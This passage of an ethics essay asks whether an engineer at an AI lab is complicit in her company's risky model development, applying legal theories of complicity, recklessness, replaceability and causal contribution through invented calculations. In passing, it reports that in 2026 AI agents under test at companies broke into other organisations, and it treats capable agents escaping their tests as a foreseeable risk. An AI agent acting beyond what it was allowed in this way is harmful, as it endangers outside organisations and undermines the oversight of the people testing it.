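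Under section 5.01(3), a person who does something designed to help another person commit a crime is guilty of an attempt, even if that person never commits or attempts it. In Britain, sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 make it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, either intending to encourage or assist it or believing that someone will commit it and that the act will help. Under section 49, it makes no difference whether anyone goes on to commit the crime. These offences are inchoate, meaning that the law punishes conduct that could lead to a crime even if the crime never happens.

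The table compares the possible outcomes for the friend, assuming that he has the state of mind each approach requires and that the shooter's game is a crime where it takes place.

| What the shooter does | Gardner | Kutz | Model Penal Code | Serious Crime Act, Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays with the friend's gun | Complicit in endangerment | Complicit in endangerment | Accomplice to reckless endangerment | Guilty of assisting an offence |
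| Plays with another gun | Only tried to help | Can be complicit, since the help might have mattered | Accomplice, because attempting to aid is enough | Guilty of assisting an offence |
| Never plays | Only tried to help | May be liable for attempted complicity | Guilty of an attempt | Guilty of assisting an offence |

The assumption about the game matters in England, which has no general crime of reckless endangerment. England has narrower crimes, such as dangerous driving, so a prosecutor would have to show that playing the game broke a more specific law.

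Some legal scholars want to rely more on inchoate offences. Yeager (1996), in *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity*, argues that much of the law of complicity should become an offence based on risk instead of harm. He thinks lawyers stretch the word "cause" when they say that a person who lends a burglar a crowbar has caused the burglary. He would focus instead on the helper's relationship to the offender, or on the dangerous character that helping reveals. Baker (2016), in *Conceptualizing Inchoate Complicity*, also argues for lesser offences as an alternative to complicity. In a separate book, Baker proposes extending section 45 of the British Act to reckless participation.

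On Yeager's approach, the friend would commit his offence by handing over the gun, whatever the shooter did with it. This might make it easier to blame the engineer too, but the blame would be for her own risky act of helping. Calling her complicit means that she shares responsibility for what her company does, and an offence of risky assistance does not support that claim.

These laws cover help with criminal conduct, and developing AI is lawful, so they don't make it a crime to work at an AI lab. They do show that the law already recognizes complicity in endangerment, and that this differs from giving help that has no effect.

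### A risk of a risk

Someone might object that the friend only made the shooter more likely to endanger the stranger. If imposing a risk is one step removed from harm, then contributing to a risk is two steps removed, and at some point the connection becomes too weak to matter.

This describes the friend's position before the game quite well. If there was an even chance that the shooter would go through with it, the stranger's chance of dying was

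1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

Lending the gun may have been wrong for this reason alone, even if the shooter had never fired. The friend would have committed that wrong as a principal. Gardner accepts that some people who help with a wrong are both accomplices and principals, so the friend could be guilty both of this wrong and of complicity in the shooting.

Once the shooter pulled the trigger, however, the friend had certainly helped. The remaining uncertainty was about where the bullet was, and that uncertainty made the shooter's act wrong. In a study of passenger boats, Busby distinguishes the risk of becoming complicit from complicity in a risk. A passenger who might get drunk and cause an accident risks becoming complicit. The friend took that kind of risk when he lent the gun, and became complicit in a risk when the shooter used it.

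If the engineer's company is already endangering people by training or running models she helped build, she is like the friend after the game. If only some future system will be dangerous, she has so far only risked becoming complicit, and it matters whether her earlier work can make her complicit once that system endangers people.

The way lawyers classify crimes also gives the objection some support. *Inchoate criminality* discusses endangerment alongside attempts, preparation, possession, and assistance and encouragement. If endangering and assisting are both inchoate, or incomplete, then assisting someone to endanger others seems doubly so. But endangerment is incomplete only relative to the harm it might cause. A failed murder attempt is incomplete in the same way, and someone who drives the would-be murderer to the victim's house is still complicit in the attempt. The chapter finds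 no case for being sceptical about inchoate crimes as a whole.

### Is everyone complicit?

If contributing to a risk is enough for complicity, almost everyone may seem complicit in something terrible. A lab depends on its engineers, but also on investors, chip makers, power companies and millions of paying customers.

Busby's account of complicity in risk is broad. He lists five grounds for it, in roughly descending order of strength: a person may help to cause the risk, choose an activity that exposes her to it, consent to it, benefit from the activity that produces it, or merely belong to a group or society in which it arises. He even counts a person who keeps a gun at home as complicit in the risk of being shot there.

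In his study of boats, some passengers are complicit in obvious ways, such as pushing in a queue or bringing flammable materials on board. He also lists passengers whose poor swimming or disability puts them in danger during an evacuation, though he adds that they may have little or no control over this. On his account, all passengers are weakly complicit because they benefit from the service. By this standard, a woman who asks a chatbot for a recipe is weakly complicit in whatever risk its maker imposes, even though she is one of the people who might be killed.

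Busby acknowledges that the idea looks overextended when nobody has done anything wrong. He also starts from the anthropologist Mary Douglas's observation that risks sometimes make people angry and not just afraid, and the anger implies wrongdoing. A broad definition does little damage when people use it to manage risks, as he intends, but it would do a great deal if they used it to assign blame.

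The argument about the friend relies on a narrower idea of complicity, which requires contributing to someone else's wrong. The poor swimmer makes an evacuation more dangerous for himself, but he isn't helping anyone do wrong. Someone who merely benefits from a wrong isn't complicit either, unless taking the benefit helps the wrong continue.

Most everyday contributions to risk also don't count as complicity because the risks are justified. A mechanic who repairs a commuter's car helps her put pedestrians at some risk, but she does no wrong by driving to work, so there is nothing for him to be complicit in. He could be complicit if he repaired the car of a customer who told him she planned to race it past a school that afternoon.

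This still includes many people connected to a lab. If the lab's risk is unjustified, its cleaners help to sustain a wrong, and so do customers who know about the risk and pay for its products. Goodin and Lepora can accept this, because someone who contributes almost nothing deserves almost no blame, at least if they don't share the wrongful purpose. Kutz can point out that the cleaners may not intend to take part in training dangerous models.

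The same difficulty arises when the wrong is a harm. Millions of taxpayers help pay for an unjust war, and philosophers find it hard to explain why those taxpayers are less responsible than a soldier who contributes very little. Few people conclude from this that nobody can be complicit in the killing. Likewise, the number of people connected to a lab is a reason to ask how much each contributes, but it doesn't rule out complicity in endangerment.

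The fact that many of the people at risk are customers also makes little difference to the engineer's case. Busby thinks that people who are complicit in a risk have a weaker claim to protection from it. But a newborn baby or a farmer who has never used a computer can't have a weaker claim for that reason, even if someone who uses a chatbot every day does.

### A wrong without a victim

Perhaps the trouble is that the friend has no harm to share responsibility for, since the stranger woke up the next morning as healthy as before. A killer's accomplice, by contrast, shares responsibility for a death and may owe the family an apology or compensation.

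If the stranger had a right not to be put at risk, the shooter infringed it and the friend helped, so the stranger was a victim even though he lost nothing. If he ever found out, he could reasonably resent both of them, and the fact that the chamber was empty would hardly excuse the friend.

Maheshwari's theory leaves it unclear whether the shooter wronged the stranger in particular. But people can be complicit in wrongs that have no particular victim. An accountant who helps a client cheat on his taxes is complicit in the cheating, although it would be hard to name anyone who suffered from it. The friend could be complicit in the same way. He would have to answer for what he did, but it would be less clear that he owed the stranger an apology.

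The objection succeeds if the sceptic is right that the shooter only showed bad character. People can't be accomplices to someone else's callousness, so the friend would have only his own attitudes to answer for. But this is the earlier doubt about whether risk alone can be a wrong, applied to the person who helps, rather than a new reason to doubt complicity in risk.

The fact that no one died does affect how serious the friend's complicity is and what people should call it. Stewart argues that convictions for a separate crime called "criminal facilitation" would gravely understate the guilt of the suppliers of the poison gas that the SS used at Auschwitz, because they contributed to mass murder. Calling the friend an accomplice to a killing would overstate his guilt. But he did more than try to help, because the shooter held the friend's gun to a sleeping man's head and pulled the trigger.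 Similarly, if the engineer's company is wrongly risking a catastrophe and she knowingly contributes to that, she is complicit in endangering billions of people, though not in anyone's death.

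## Does work done before the risk is imposed count, and what must the employee foresee?

The friend lent his revolver for a game that the shooter went on to play. But an engineer's work may sit unused for months or never be used at all, as when she helps train a model that her company then shelves. Whether she has contributed to a wrong depends on when the company starts to impose a risk, and whether she shares responsibility for it also depends on what she knew or should have known.

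### When does the lab impose the risk?

Loading the gun, spinning the cylinder and taking aim were slightly dangerous, because guns can go off by accident, but the shooter imposed the one-in-six risk only when he pulled the trigger. A lab has no single step equivalent to pulling the trigger. It trains a model, its staff test and use the model inside the company, and then it may release the model to the public.

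Release is the clearest case. If a company publishes the files that make up a model, anyone can copy them and the company can't get them back. If it runs the model on its own computers for paying customers, it can switch the model off, though perhaps only after something has gone badly wrong.

Internal use can also endanger outsiders. In the break-ins of 2026, companies were only testing the agents that attacked other organisations. Training is harder to classify. It already endangers outsiders if it includes letting the model act on computers with some route to the internet. Otherwise it may seem more like preparation, because a finished model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it, though someone might steal the file.

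Suppose the engineer works on a training run that ends in March. The company starts using the model internally in April and plans to release it in June, but cancels the release. If the release was the only step that would have imposed an unjustified risk, she hasn't contributed to a wrong, like the man whose crowbar reached the prison after the prisoner had died. If the internal use was already too dangerous, she became complicit in April, and cancelling the release doesn't undo that. If the training itself was too dangerous, she was complicit while doing the work.

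An employee could become complicit even after resigning. If she left in March and the company began using her work dangerously in April, she would be like a friend who lent his revolver for a game of Russian roulette and moved abroad before it began.

### The last act

In *When Are Inchoate Crimes Culpable and Why?* (2009), a chapter of *Crime and Culpability*, the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that a person acts culpably, and so deserves blame, only when he unleashes a risk that he believes he can no longer fully control by reason and will alone. This is a version of the "last act" test. The Model Penal Code sets the threshold earlier, at a "substantial step" towards the crime.

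Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, give several reasons for waiting so long. Someone who plans a wrong can still change his mind. His intention always depends on conditions, and nobody knows what the circumstances will be when the time comes to act. People also waver, which makes it hard to say how culpable they are for a plan. Alexander and Ferzan would therefore let the state punish preparation only to prevent harm, not because the person deserves it.

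Under this rule, a lab that trains a dangerous model but keeps it switched off has not yet done anything culpable, provided the lab believes the model is under its control.

Critics think the last-act rule lets off too many people. Simons (2010), in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, gives the example of a terrorist who has planned to blow up an airliner and is confident that his bomb can't explode until he presses a switch. Under the rule, he deserves no punishment until he presses it. Simons rejects the rule but points out that it covers more conduct than it first seems to. A man carrying a loaded gun usually realises that he might drop it, or that it might go off in a struggle. If so, he has already unleashed a small risk that he can't control. Similarly, managers who know about the break-ins of 2026 can hardly be certain that a capable agent will stay inside a test. Unless they are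 certain, they unleash some risk as soon as they start running it.

The rule still favours the overconfident. Simons describes a driver who speeds around a blind curve, sure he can stop in time. Because he believes he is in control, Alexander and Ferzan would not punish him. A lab that wrongly trusts its safeguards could escape blame in the same way.

Sandroni and Katz (2022), in *Redoing Criminal Law*, suggest a further reason why Alexander and Ferzan need the last-act rule. A man facing bankruptcy who finds he can embezzle money with almost no chance of being caught will probably do it. If raising the probability of one's own future wrongdoing were enough for guilt, he would be guilty before he took any money. A lab that trains a model under heavy commercial pressure to release it is in a similar position, and under the rule it is not guilty until it releases the model.

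The engineer can't rely on this, because the company decides whether to use the model. The company can still avoid misusing it by changing its mind, but once the engineer's code is part of the company's systems, she no longer controls it and can't prevent the misuse by changing her mind. Her last act may therefore come months before the company's, and on Alexander and Ferzan's account she could be culpable while her employer is not.

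### Risking what other people will do

That result is less odd than it sounds, because Alexander and Ferzan don't think the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity. As Simons explains, they would ask only whether someone recklessly increased the risk that others would commit crimes. They also hold that culpability doesn't depend on outcomes. So an engineer who expected her company to use a model recklessly would be just as culpable if the company shelved it. But she would be to blame only for her own risky act, as under Yeager's proposed offence, not as an accomplice.

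Holding people responsible for every wrong they make more likely would demand far too much of them. In *Risking Other People's Riskings* (2018), Alexander and Ferzan argue that some of the harm others may do doesn't count on a person's "ledger". Sandroni and Katz illustrate the idea with a person who risks starting a small fire. In one case the wind could spread it, and in the other his companion could. He has to allow for the wind. But if he also had to give up his plans because his companion might do wrong, the companion would be limiting his options in a way he has a right not to accept.

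This might excuse a mathematician who publishes a theorem that a lab later finds useful. It is a weaker excuse for an engineer, because she writes training code for her company to train models with, not for a separate project of her own. Merchants are somewhere in between, and Alexander and Ferzan call them a "hard case" in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*. The engineer sells her labour much as a shopkeeper sells petrol, but she usually knows far more about what the buyer will do with it.

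In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) keeps the connection between the two people's wrongs. He discusses conduct that is wrong only because it may enable someone else to do wrong. For example, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The employee shares responsibility for the damage if leaving the keys made the joyride significantly more likely, the joyride would not have happened otherwise, and he knew this or was in a position to know it.

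If no vandal had come, the employee would still have been careless, but he would have had no damage to answer for. Bazargan-Forward would say he had been lucky. We can treat the engineer's early work the same way. It may be wrong when she does it, because the company might use it to endanger people, but she becomes complicit only if the company does so.

It may seem that people who contribute early always take a smaller risk than those who act later, since the later person might never act. Bazargan-Forward uses an example from a referee to show that this is not always so. In terms of the bulldozer, suppose there is a 95% chance that a wild driver finds the keys and a 5% chance that a careful one does. The wild driver will cause damage with 95% probability and the careful one with 5%. The chance that leaving the keys leads to damage is

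0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%.

If the careful driver is the one who turns up, her joyride carries only a 5% risk, so the employee took a greater risk than she did. Similarly, an engineer who makes a dangerous training method available to the whole industry might take a greater risk than the careful lab that ends up using it.

Bazargan-Forward's main claim is that the vandal wrongs the employee as well as the property owner, because she makes him answerable for something he never wanted. A lab could wrong its staff in the same way. Suppose an engineer builds a system for finding dangerous abilities in models, and her company uses it to strengthen those abilities against her wishes. She may share responsibility for the result, but she also has a complaint against the company. Her complaint would be much weaker if she had expected this and not cared. Bazargan-Forward gives the example of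 a man who gets rid of his guns by throwing them out of his car window in a high-crime neighborhood. Someone who picks one up and commits murder with it wrongs him too, but he would be a hypocrite to complain.

### Must the helper intend the wrong?

Someone who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter without intending any harm, but an accomplice must usually intend to help with the crime. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) finds three reasons for this difference.

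One argument is that the accomplice's guilt should match the principal's. Imagine a bedridden man who needs papers from his employer's safe. He gives the combination to a career burglar who can fetch them, knowing the burglar may come back later and steal the cash. If the burglar does, convicting both men of burglary would be unfair, because the burglar intended to steal and the bedridden man only took the risk that he would.

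Kadish argues that this reason no longer applies when the principal's own crime is recklessness. He adapts an example from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, in which a father gives his son the car keys to go and buy petrol. The father knows that his son has barely learned to drive and likes to take wild risks. The son goes for a joyride and kills someone. Both father and son were reckless with other people's lives.

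Williams objects that the father was reckless with keys, whereas the crime is reckless driving. Kadish replies that accomplices never do what the principal does. A person who supplies a weapon doesn't strike the blow, but he can still be guilty if his state of mind is as bad as the crime requires. Most people will think the father less blameworthy than the son, but Kadish takes this as a reason to give him a lighter sentence, not to acquit him.

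The lab's alleged wrong is also recklessness, so the engineer can be complicit without wanting a catastrophe. If she knowingly takes an unjustified risk that her company will endanger people, her fault is of the same kind as the company's. But if the company's managers secretly meant to kill people and she merely suspected it, she would be reckless, but it would be wrong to call her an accomplice to murder.

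An employee's state of mind is often closer to knowledge than to the father's recklessness. The father didn't know whether his son would drive dangerously, but an engineer on a training run already under way knows that the company is training the model and is uncertain only about what will follow. If she believes the training is dangerous, and the alleged wrong is creating that danger, she is knowingly helping to create it. Kadish reports that English courts have generally accepted knowledge as enough for complicity, though most American states require that the helper's purpose be to help with the crime. His argument about recklessness matters most for early work, when the employee can't tell whether the company will ever use that work dangerously.

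The second reason for requiring intention is that people could not go about their ordinary business if they had to worry about every crime they might be helping with. The Model Penal Code's drafters had this worry about an employee who processes a shipment he knows to be illegal. Williams thought it absurd that a taxi driver could become a criminal because he suspected his passenger of being one. Kadish answers that suspicion alone falls well short of recklessness as the Code defines it. He would also limit guilt to help that makes a substantial difference, which would excuse someone who shows an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt. The same limit would excuse a lab's canteen staff, but probably not someone who keeps its training runs going.

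Kadish thinks the real obstacle is the third reason, an ethic of individualism. Many people believe they are responsible for what they do and not for what others do, unless they intentionally join in. They also regard human choices as different from other causes. Suppose a man drives over a mountain in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, and skids into a hitchhiker. The accident also required sudden rain, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker in the wrong place, but nobody blames the driver less for that. People do blame the father less, because his son had to choose to drive badly.

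Kadish doesn't find this distinction rationally convincing, and suspects it is a product of evolution. But he warns that laws can't depart too far from what people deeply feel. He also doesn't recommend punishing reckless helpers more widely, because he thinks America already uses its criminal law too much. Even if he is right on both points, we can still criticise a reckless helper morally.

Even if we accept the individualist ethic, it protects the father better than the engineer, because the father wanted petrol and his son did something else, while the engineer has intentionally joined in building her company's models. The ethic better defends someone whose company put her work to a use she had never agreed to.

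People who worked long ago also have a good defence. Kadish accepts that the probability of harm falls with each additional person whose choice must come between an act and the harm, until the risk is too small for the act to be reckless. Someone who wrote a general-purpose programming tool ten years ago is not complicit, because she could not have foreseen the danger, including which company would use the tool or for what. The fact that her work came early would not be enough to excuse her.

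### Three engineers

Anna, Ben and Clara do the same job on the same training run. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's work will cause a global catastrophe. Ben sincerely thinks the chance is negligible. Clara avoids thinking about it. Suppose the evidence indicates a serious risk and the company is wrong to impose it.

In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, the legal scholar Paul Robinson separates the question of which risks are forbidden from the question of when a particular person deserves blame for ignoring or failing to notice one. Engineers can therefore differ in how much blame they deserve for the same wrongful conduct by their company.

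Anna's case is the easiest to judge. Under a subjective standard such as Alexander and Ferzan's, people are culpable if their reasons for taking a risk don't justify the risk they believe they are taking. Anna believes the risk is 10%, so her reasons must actually be very good, whatever she thinks of them. An evidence-based standard gives the same result, since the evidence supports her fears. She might have a defence if she took the job to make the company safer and had grounds for thinking she could.

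Ben is not culpable under the subjective standard, even if his optimism is foolish. Alexander and Ferzan reject blame for negligence because they think people can't control whether they notice a risk. They give the example of a couple who start running a bath for their small child and go downstairs to greet their dinner guests, intending to return in time. The parents become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the bath, with tragic results. Alexander and Ferzan argue that once the parents have forgotten, they have no power to make themselves remember.

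Many people will blame the parents anyway. Simons would ask what someone with the same beliefs would have noticed if she had paid as much attention as others may fairly expect. This is a better test for Ben too, because he hasn't forgotten anything. Industry leaders have said publicly that their work could be catastrophic. If Ben has studied the arguments and has serious reasons for rejecting them, as Newport does for rejecting predictions of extinction, he may be mistaken without being at fault. If he has simply adopted the opinion that suits his career, he should have known better. That would make him negligent rather than reckless, and less blameworthy than Anna if she has no good reason for her work. Negligence is still enough for complicity on the accounts of Bazargan-Forward and of Goodin and Lepora, which cover people who should have known what they were contributing to.

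Clara is harder to judge, because people avoid thinking about something for different reasons. Alexander and Ferzan don't require a person to have the risk clearly in mind. They describe a driver who runs a red light with only a vague sense that it is dangerous. If she would say, after a moment's thought, that she might hit a pedestrian, they count her as aware of that risk. Clara may be like this driver, because if she changes the subject whenever a colleague mentions catastrophe out of fear that he might be right, she already has some idea of the danger.

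Simons doubts that this test can separate recklessness from negligence. A driver who looks away from the road to change a CD, without thinking about the danger, could also name the risks if someone asked him. So if Clara counts as aware merely because she could name them, almost every careless person does too. If she must instead have some sense of danger while she works, her guilt depends on a half-formed thought that even she may be unable to describe.

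The subjective standard would excuse the employee if she had never wondered what the models might do. According to an objection in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, Alexander and Ferzan would likewise have to excuse a practical joker for risking a death if he fakes an attack and never considers that someone might use deadly force to stop him. They could still blame him for the fear he causes. It seems wrong to excuse people because they gave no thought to others' safety.

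An evidence-based standard avoids this because it depends on what Clara would have learned with reasonable effort, so she gains no advantage over Anna by refusing to look. If only conscious fears counted, the employees who took the danger most seriously would be the easiest to blame, and a cynical company could protect its staff by discouraging them from reading about it. If Clara deliberately avoided the subject, she can be blamed for that decision even under a subjective standard, because she knew then that there might be something to find.

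If the evidence instead shows that the risk is negligible, and the company knows this, none of the three is complicit. But it still reflects badly on Anna if she had no good reason to help with something she believed had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

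## How much of the risk belongs to one employee?

Anna, Ben and Clara do the same job, so they contribute equally to whatever their company does, but it is harder to say how much each contributes. After a killing, investigators can work back from the death to find out who sold the gun, who drove the car and whose bullet hit the victim. If a lab with a thousand employees is exposing everyone to a 5% chance of catastrophe, the wrong is only a risk, and nothing has happened yet that would show whose work mattered.

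One way to measure an engineer's share of the risk is by how much lower the total would be without her. Another is by what she contributed to the project, regardless of what would have happened without her. A third option is to ignore amounts and consider only whether she belongs to the group that imposes the risk.

These measures can give different results. If the shooter had an identical gun at home, the friend contributed his revolver without raising the stranger's risk. If the two men had planned the game together, the friend would have taken part even by only keeping watch at the door.

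### An invented calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance that her company launches a dangerous system from 90% to 90.1%, and that the launch carries a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Her work then increases the probability of catastrophe by

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. Multiplying this by 8 billion gives 400,000 expected deaths.

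Now suppose there is a 99% chance that, without her, the company would have hired someone who did the same work equally well. The risk she adds is then a hundredth as large: one in two million, or 4,000 expected deaths.

Her work might also make the system safer. Suppose nobody would have replaced her, and that she raises the chance of a launch as before but cuts the risk from a launch from 5% to 4.99%. The total risk is

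without her: 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%

with her: 0.901 × 0.0499 ≈ 4.496%.

Her increment is now negative, at about 320,000 fewer expected deaths. Cutting the risk from a launch by just 0.006 percentage points would have offset the greater chance of a launch. Nobody can estimate the danger of an AI system that precisely, so an engineer who wants to keep her job can easily choose figures that make her work look beneficial.

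The figure of 400,000 expected deaths is an average over very different outcomes. The engineer's work will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, but there is a tiny chance that it will determine whether everyone dies. In no realistic outcome does it kill 400,000 people.

The engineer adds very little to any one person's risk. For someone with 40 years left to live, the company's one-in-20,000 risk of death shortens life by about 18 hours on average, and the engineer's one-in-two-million share shortens it by about 10 minutes. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would find that people have a serious complaint against the company and hardly any against the engineer. But if employees had to answer only for the risk they each added, a company could impose a grave risk through a thousand employees without anyone having much of a complaint against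 any of them.

The risks that individual employees add don't have to sum to the total risk. Suppose a launch carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and needs 100 engineers, and the company has exactly 100, with no replacements available. If any one of them left, the launch couldn't happen, so each adds the full 5%, and their contributions sum to 500%. If the company hires one more engineer, it can launch without any one of them, so each now adds nothing, although the total risk is still 5%.

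An increment is therefore the difference an engineer's choice would make to the risk, not her share of it. Knowing that difference helps her decide what to do. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that people choosing between two actions should compare what would happen after each, instead of splitting the credit for a joint result. But we may also want to know who is responsible for a launch that has already happened, and we can't learn that by comparing her options.

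### Annie and the revolver

In *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk*, Byrne separates two things an employee might be doing. In the paper's example, a gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette on Ben with four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers. The gunslinger loads his four bullets, spins the cylinder and shoots Ben dead.

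Annie raised Ben's risk of death from one in two to two in three. But she didn't raise the risk that she would kill him, because if he died, the gunslinger would be his killer.

Byrne takes it as obvious that Annie wronged Ben, and concludes that she did so by increasing his risk of death. Byrne rejects the explanation that Ben would have lived if she had left the guns alone. That would have depended on exactly how hard the gunslinger spun the other cylinder, and Byrne thinks there is no fact about that. Byrne also rejects the explanation that Annie affected whether Ben would die, because a bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye just before the spin did that too, without wronging Ben.

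This helps with the engineer's case, because nobody can say whether her company would have launched the system without her. If Byrne is right, that question may have no answer, but the engineer may still have raised the chance of a launch.

However, Ben dies in this case, and Byrne leaves open whether Annie would have wronged Ben if he had survived. Byrne sees no practical difference between wronging Ben by putting him at risk and merely risking wronging him. Byrne's case therefore can't show that the engineer has wronged anyone so far.

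For most employees, what matters is the risk that people will die. Like Annie, they make a catastrophe more likely through someone else's decisions. If they were responsible only for the risk that they themselves would kill someone, almost nobody at a lab would be responsible for any risk, however much danger they had added.

The distinction still matters because it affects whether an employee can make up for the risk she adds. Suppose Annie swaps the revolvers and then steals one of the bullets. The gunslinger now has three bullets in six chambers, so Ben's risk is back to one in two. Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged Ben, even if the gun kills him. His best guess at the reason is that this kind of risk is like money in a bank account that several people have paid into. It makes no sense to ask which dollars came from whom, or to call part of Ben's risk "Annie's". If so, no part of the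 lab's risk belongs to the engineer either, and she can only have raised or lowered the total.

A person can offset a risk she imposes by preventing a similar one, but she can't offset a killing this way. If Annie fires a bullet into the air and then stops another person from doing the same, the total risk is what it would have been without her. But if her bullet lands on Ben, she has still killed him. So an engineer who also does safety work might offset the risk she adds, but a company whose system killed people would still have killed them, even if it had prevented many reckless launches by its rivals.

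Byrne also thinks timing matters. Suppose Annie takes two bullets from one gunslinger in the morning, and he fires at Ben and misses. In the afternoon, she gives a second gunslinger a deadlier revolver, and he kills Ben. Her two acts cancel out over the whole day, but Byrne says she still wrongs Ben, because the first gunslinger had already fired when she gave the second the deadlier revolver. In the same way, an engineer could not use her safety work on last year's model to offset the danger she adds to this year's.

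Annie would be more than a contributor if she created the danger herself. Byrne thinks she would have killed Ben if the gunslinger had been practising with blanks and she had slipped in a live round. An employee might do something similar by secretly disabling the safeguards on an otherwise harmless system. By contrast, an engineer on an ordinary training run only adds to a danger that her colleagues are also creating.

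### Kaiserman's degrees of contribution

In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) argues that the law should stop treating helpers as accomplices. One of his complaints is that guilt as an accomplice is all or nothing. He cites cases in which people counted as accomplices for holding a thief's baby while the thief emptied a cash register, or for bringing lunch to a man making illegal liquor. Judges can usually give such helpers lighter sentences, but in England anyone guilty of murder, including an accomplice, must receive a life sentence. Kaiserman would replace this system with new crimes of contributing to a harm and punish people according to how much they contributed.

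He defines a cause as one of a group of events that were together enough to produce an effect, with none to spare. The nearer an event came to being enough by itself, the more it contributed. The formula is

contribution = P(effect, given this cause) ÷ the sum of P(effect, given each cause).

Suppose one person sells a killer a gun and another helps him find the victim. If guns are easy to buy and the victim is well hidden, the person who helped find the victim contributed much more than the seller. The reverse is true if guns are scarce and the victim is easy to find.

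The new crimes Kaiserman proposes require contributing to harm, so the engineer can't have committed any of them before a catastrophe happens. He also rejects basing a helper's guilt on having raised the risk of harm, because a gun seller would then be equally guilty whether the killer used the gun or lost it on the way home.

But his account of causes works for any event, and a launch is an event. Suppose a launch required only the engineer's work and a supplier's chips. Before either of them agreed to help, the company had a 99% chance of finding the engineering somewhere and a 10% chance of finding enough chips. Given her work, the chance of a launch was then 10%, and given the supplier's chips, it was 99%. The formula gives

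engineer: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

supplier: 0.99 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 91%.

So we can use Kaiserman's measure before anyone is harmed, provided we apply it to the launch. It then gives the employee's share in causing the launch, which we can't turn into a share of the risk by multiplying it by 5%. That share counts against her only if the launch was wrong.

Kaiserman would still not call her complicit, because he thinks people should answer only for what they have done themselves. His view has a clear advantage in cases where one person deceives another into causing harm. In one of his examples, a man hands someone a loaded gun, says it contains blanks and encourages him to fire it at a woman to frighten her. The shooter kills the woman but doesn't commit murder, so the man who tricked him can't be an accomplice to murder, although he seems the worse of the two. Similarly, if an employee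 hid alarming test results from her managers, they might reasonably think the launch was safe. They would then have done no wrong for her to be complicit in, but Kaiserman could still hold her responsible for her part in the launch.

Dividing responsibility by contribution has a serious drawback. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* imagines a man whose rival has fallen into a pit. The man recruits a million people to bury the rival by dropping in one grain of sand each. If people are responsible only in proportion to what they contribute, nobody is significantly to blame.

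Kaiserman's formula would presumably give each of them about a millionth of the contribution to the death. He could reply that contribution is only one part of responsibility, and that each of them fully intended the death. But he thinks a smaller contribution should bring a shorter sentence when other things are equal, so a murderer would still get a shorter sentence by recruiting helpers.

Some philosophers, such as Kutz, think that intentionally taking part is enough for complicity. They avoid this problem because all million people joined in burying a man. But participation alone doesn't explain why a lab's head of research should answer for more than a junior tester. This view also makes offsetting harder. If the engineer is one of the people who launch the system together, she is closer to the gunslinger than to Annie, and stealing a bullet would not clear her.

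It seems best to use participation to decide whether an employee shares responsibility, and contribution to decide how much. The second judgment will be rough. Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation can't capture the differences in contribution that matter morally. We can say that an engineer contributed more than the canteen staff and less than the head of research, but a figure like 9% is too precise outside an invented example.

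### If she doesn't do it, someone else will

An engineer might say that her contribution doesn't matter because the company could easily replace her. People who give careers advice use the same reasoning about good deeds. In an example quoted on the EA Forum, a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations but makes less difference than it seems, because someone else would probably have taken the job. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, applies this reasoning to people who take morally controversial jobs to give their earnings to charity, and considers the objections that such work does harm or compromises their integrity.

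Most people seem to give some weight to the argument that being replaceable makes a person less responsible. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked participants about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the village had four carpenters but only two tailors, the tailor who helped was harder to replace than the carpenter. Across three experiments, participants held people less responsible for the finished ship when others could easily have taken their place.

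These experiments don't show that a replaceable engineer deserves less blame, because the ships were always finished and people may divide credit differently from blame. Wu and Gerstenberg also describe an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to have a mouse killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. Traders can tell themselves that someone else will do the deal if they don't. That excuse may make people more willing to do harm, which is a reason to distrust it.

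The engineer may also be harder to replace than she thinks. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) suggests that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that when one person fills a vacancy, someone else may have to fill the job that person left, and so on down a chain. If the engineer turned down her job and the company hired someone from another lab, the company might lose nothing, but the other lab would be short of an engineer. So even if her company could replace her, the industry as a whole might not have created the same risk without her.

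With a 99% chance of an equal replacement, the invented calculation still gave 4,000 expected deaths. An engineer who discounts her harm because someone else would have done the same work must discount her good work too. A 99% chance that someone equally good would have done her safety research reduces the expected deaths it prevents from 320,000 to 3,200.

But suppose the company really could have replaced her the same afternoon. Her work would then have changed nothing, and she could reasonably say that taking the job made nobody worse off. That can help to justify taking the job, but she still contributed to what the company did, because it used her work and the person who might have replaced her did none of it. On Kaiserman's formula, the 99% chance of finding the engineering elsewhere made her share of the launch small, but not zero.

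### When there is more than enough help

Besides arguing that someone else would have replaced her, the engineer could point to the colleagues who worked alongside her. If 101 engineers worked on a launch that needed only 100, the company would have launched without her, and the same is true of each of her colleagues. The launch was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

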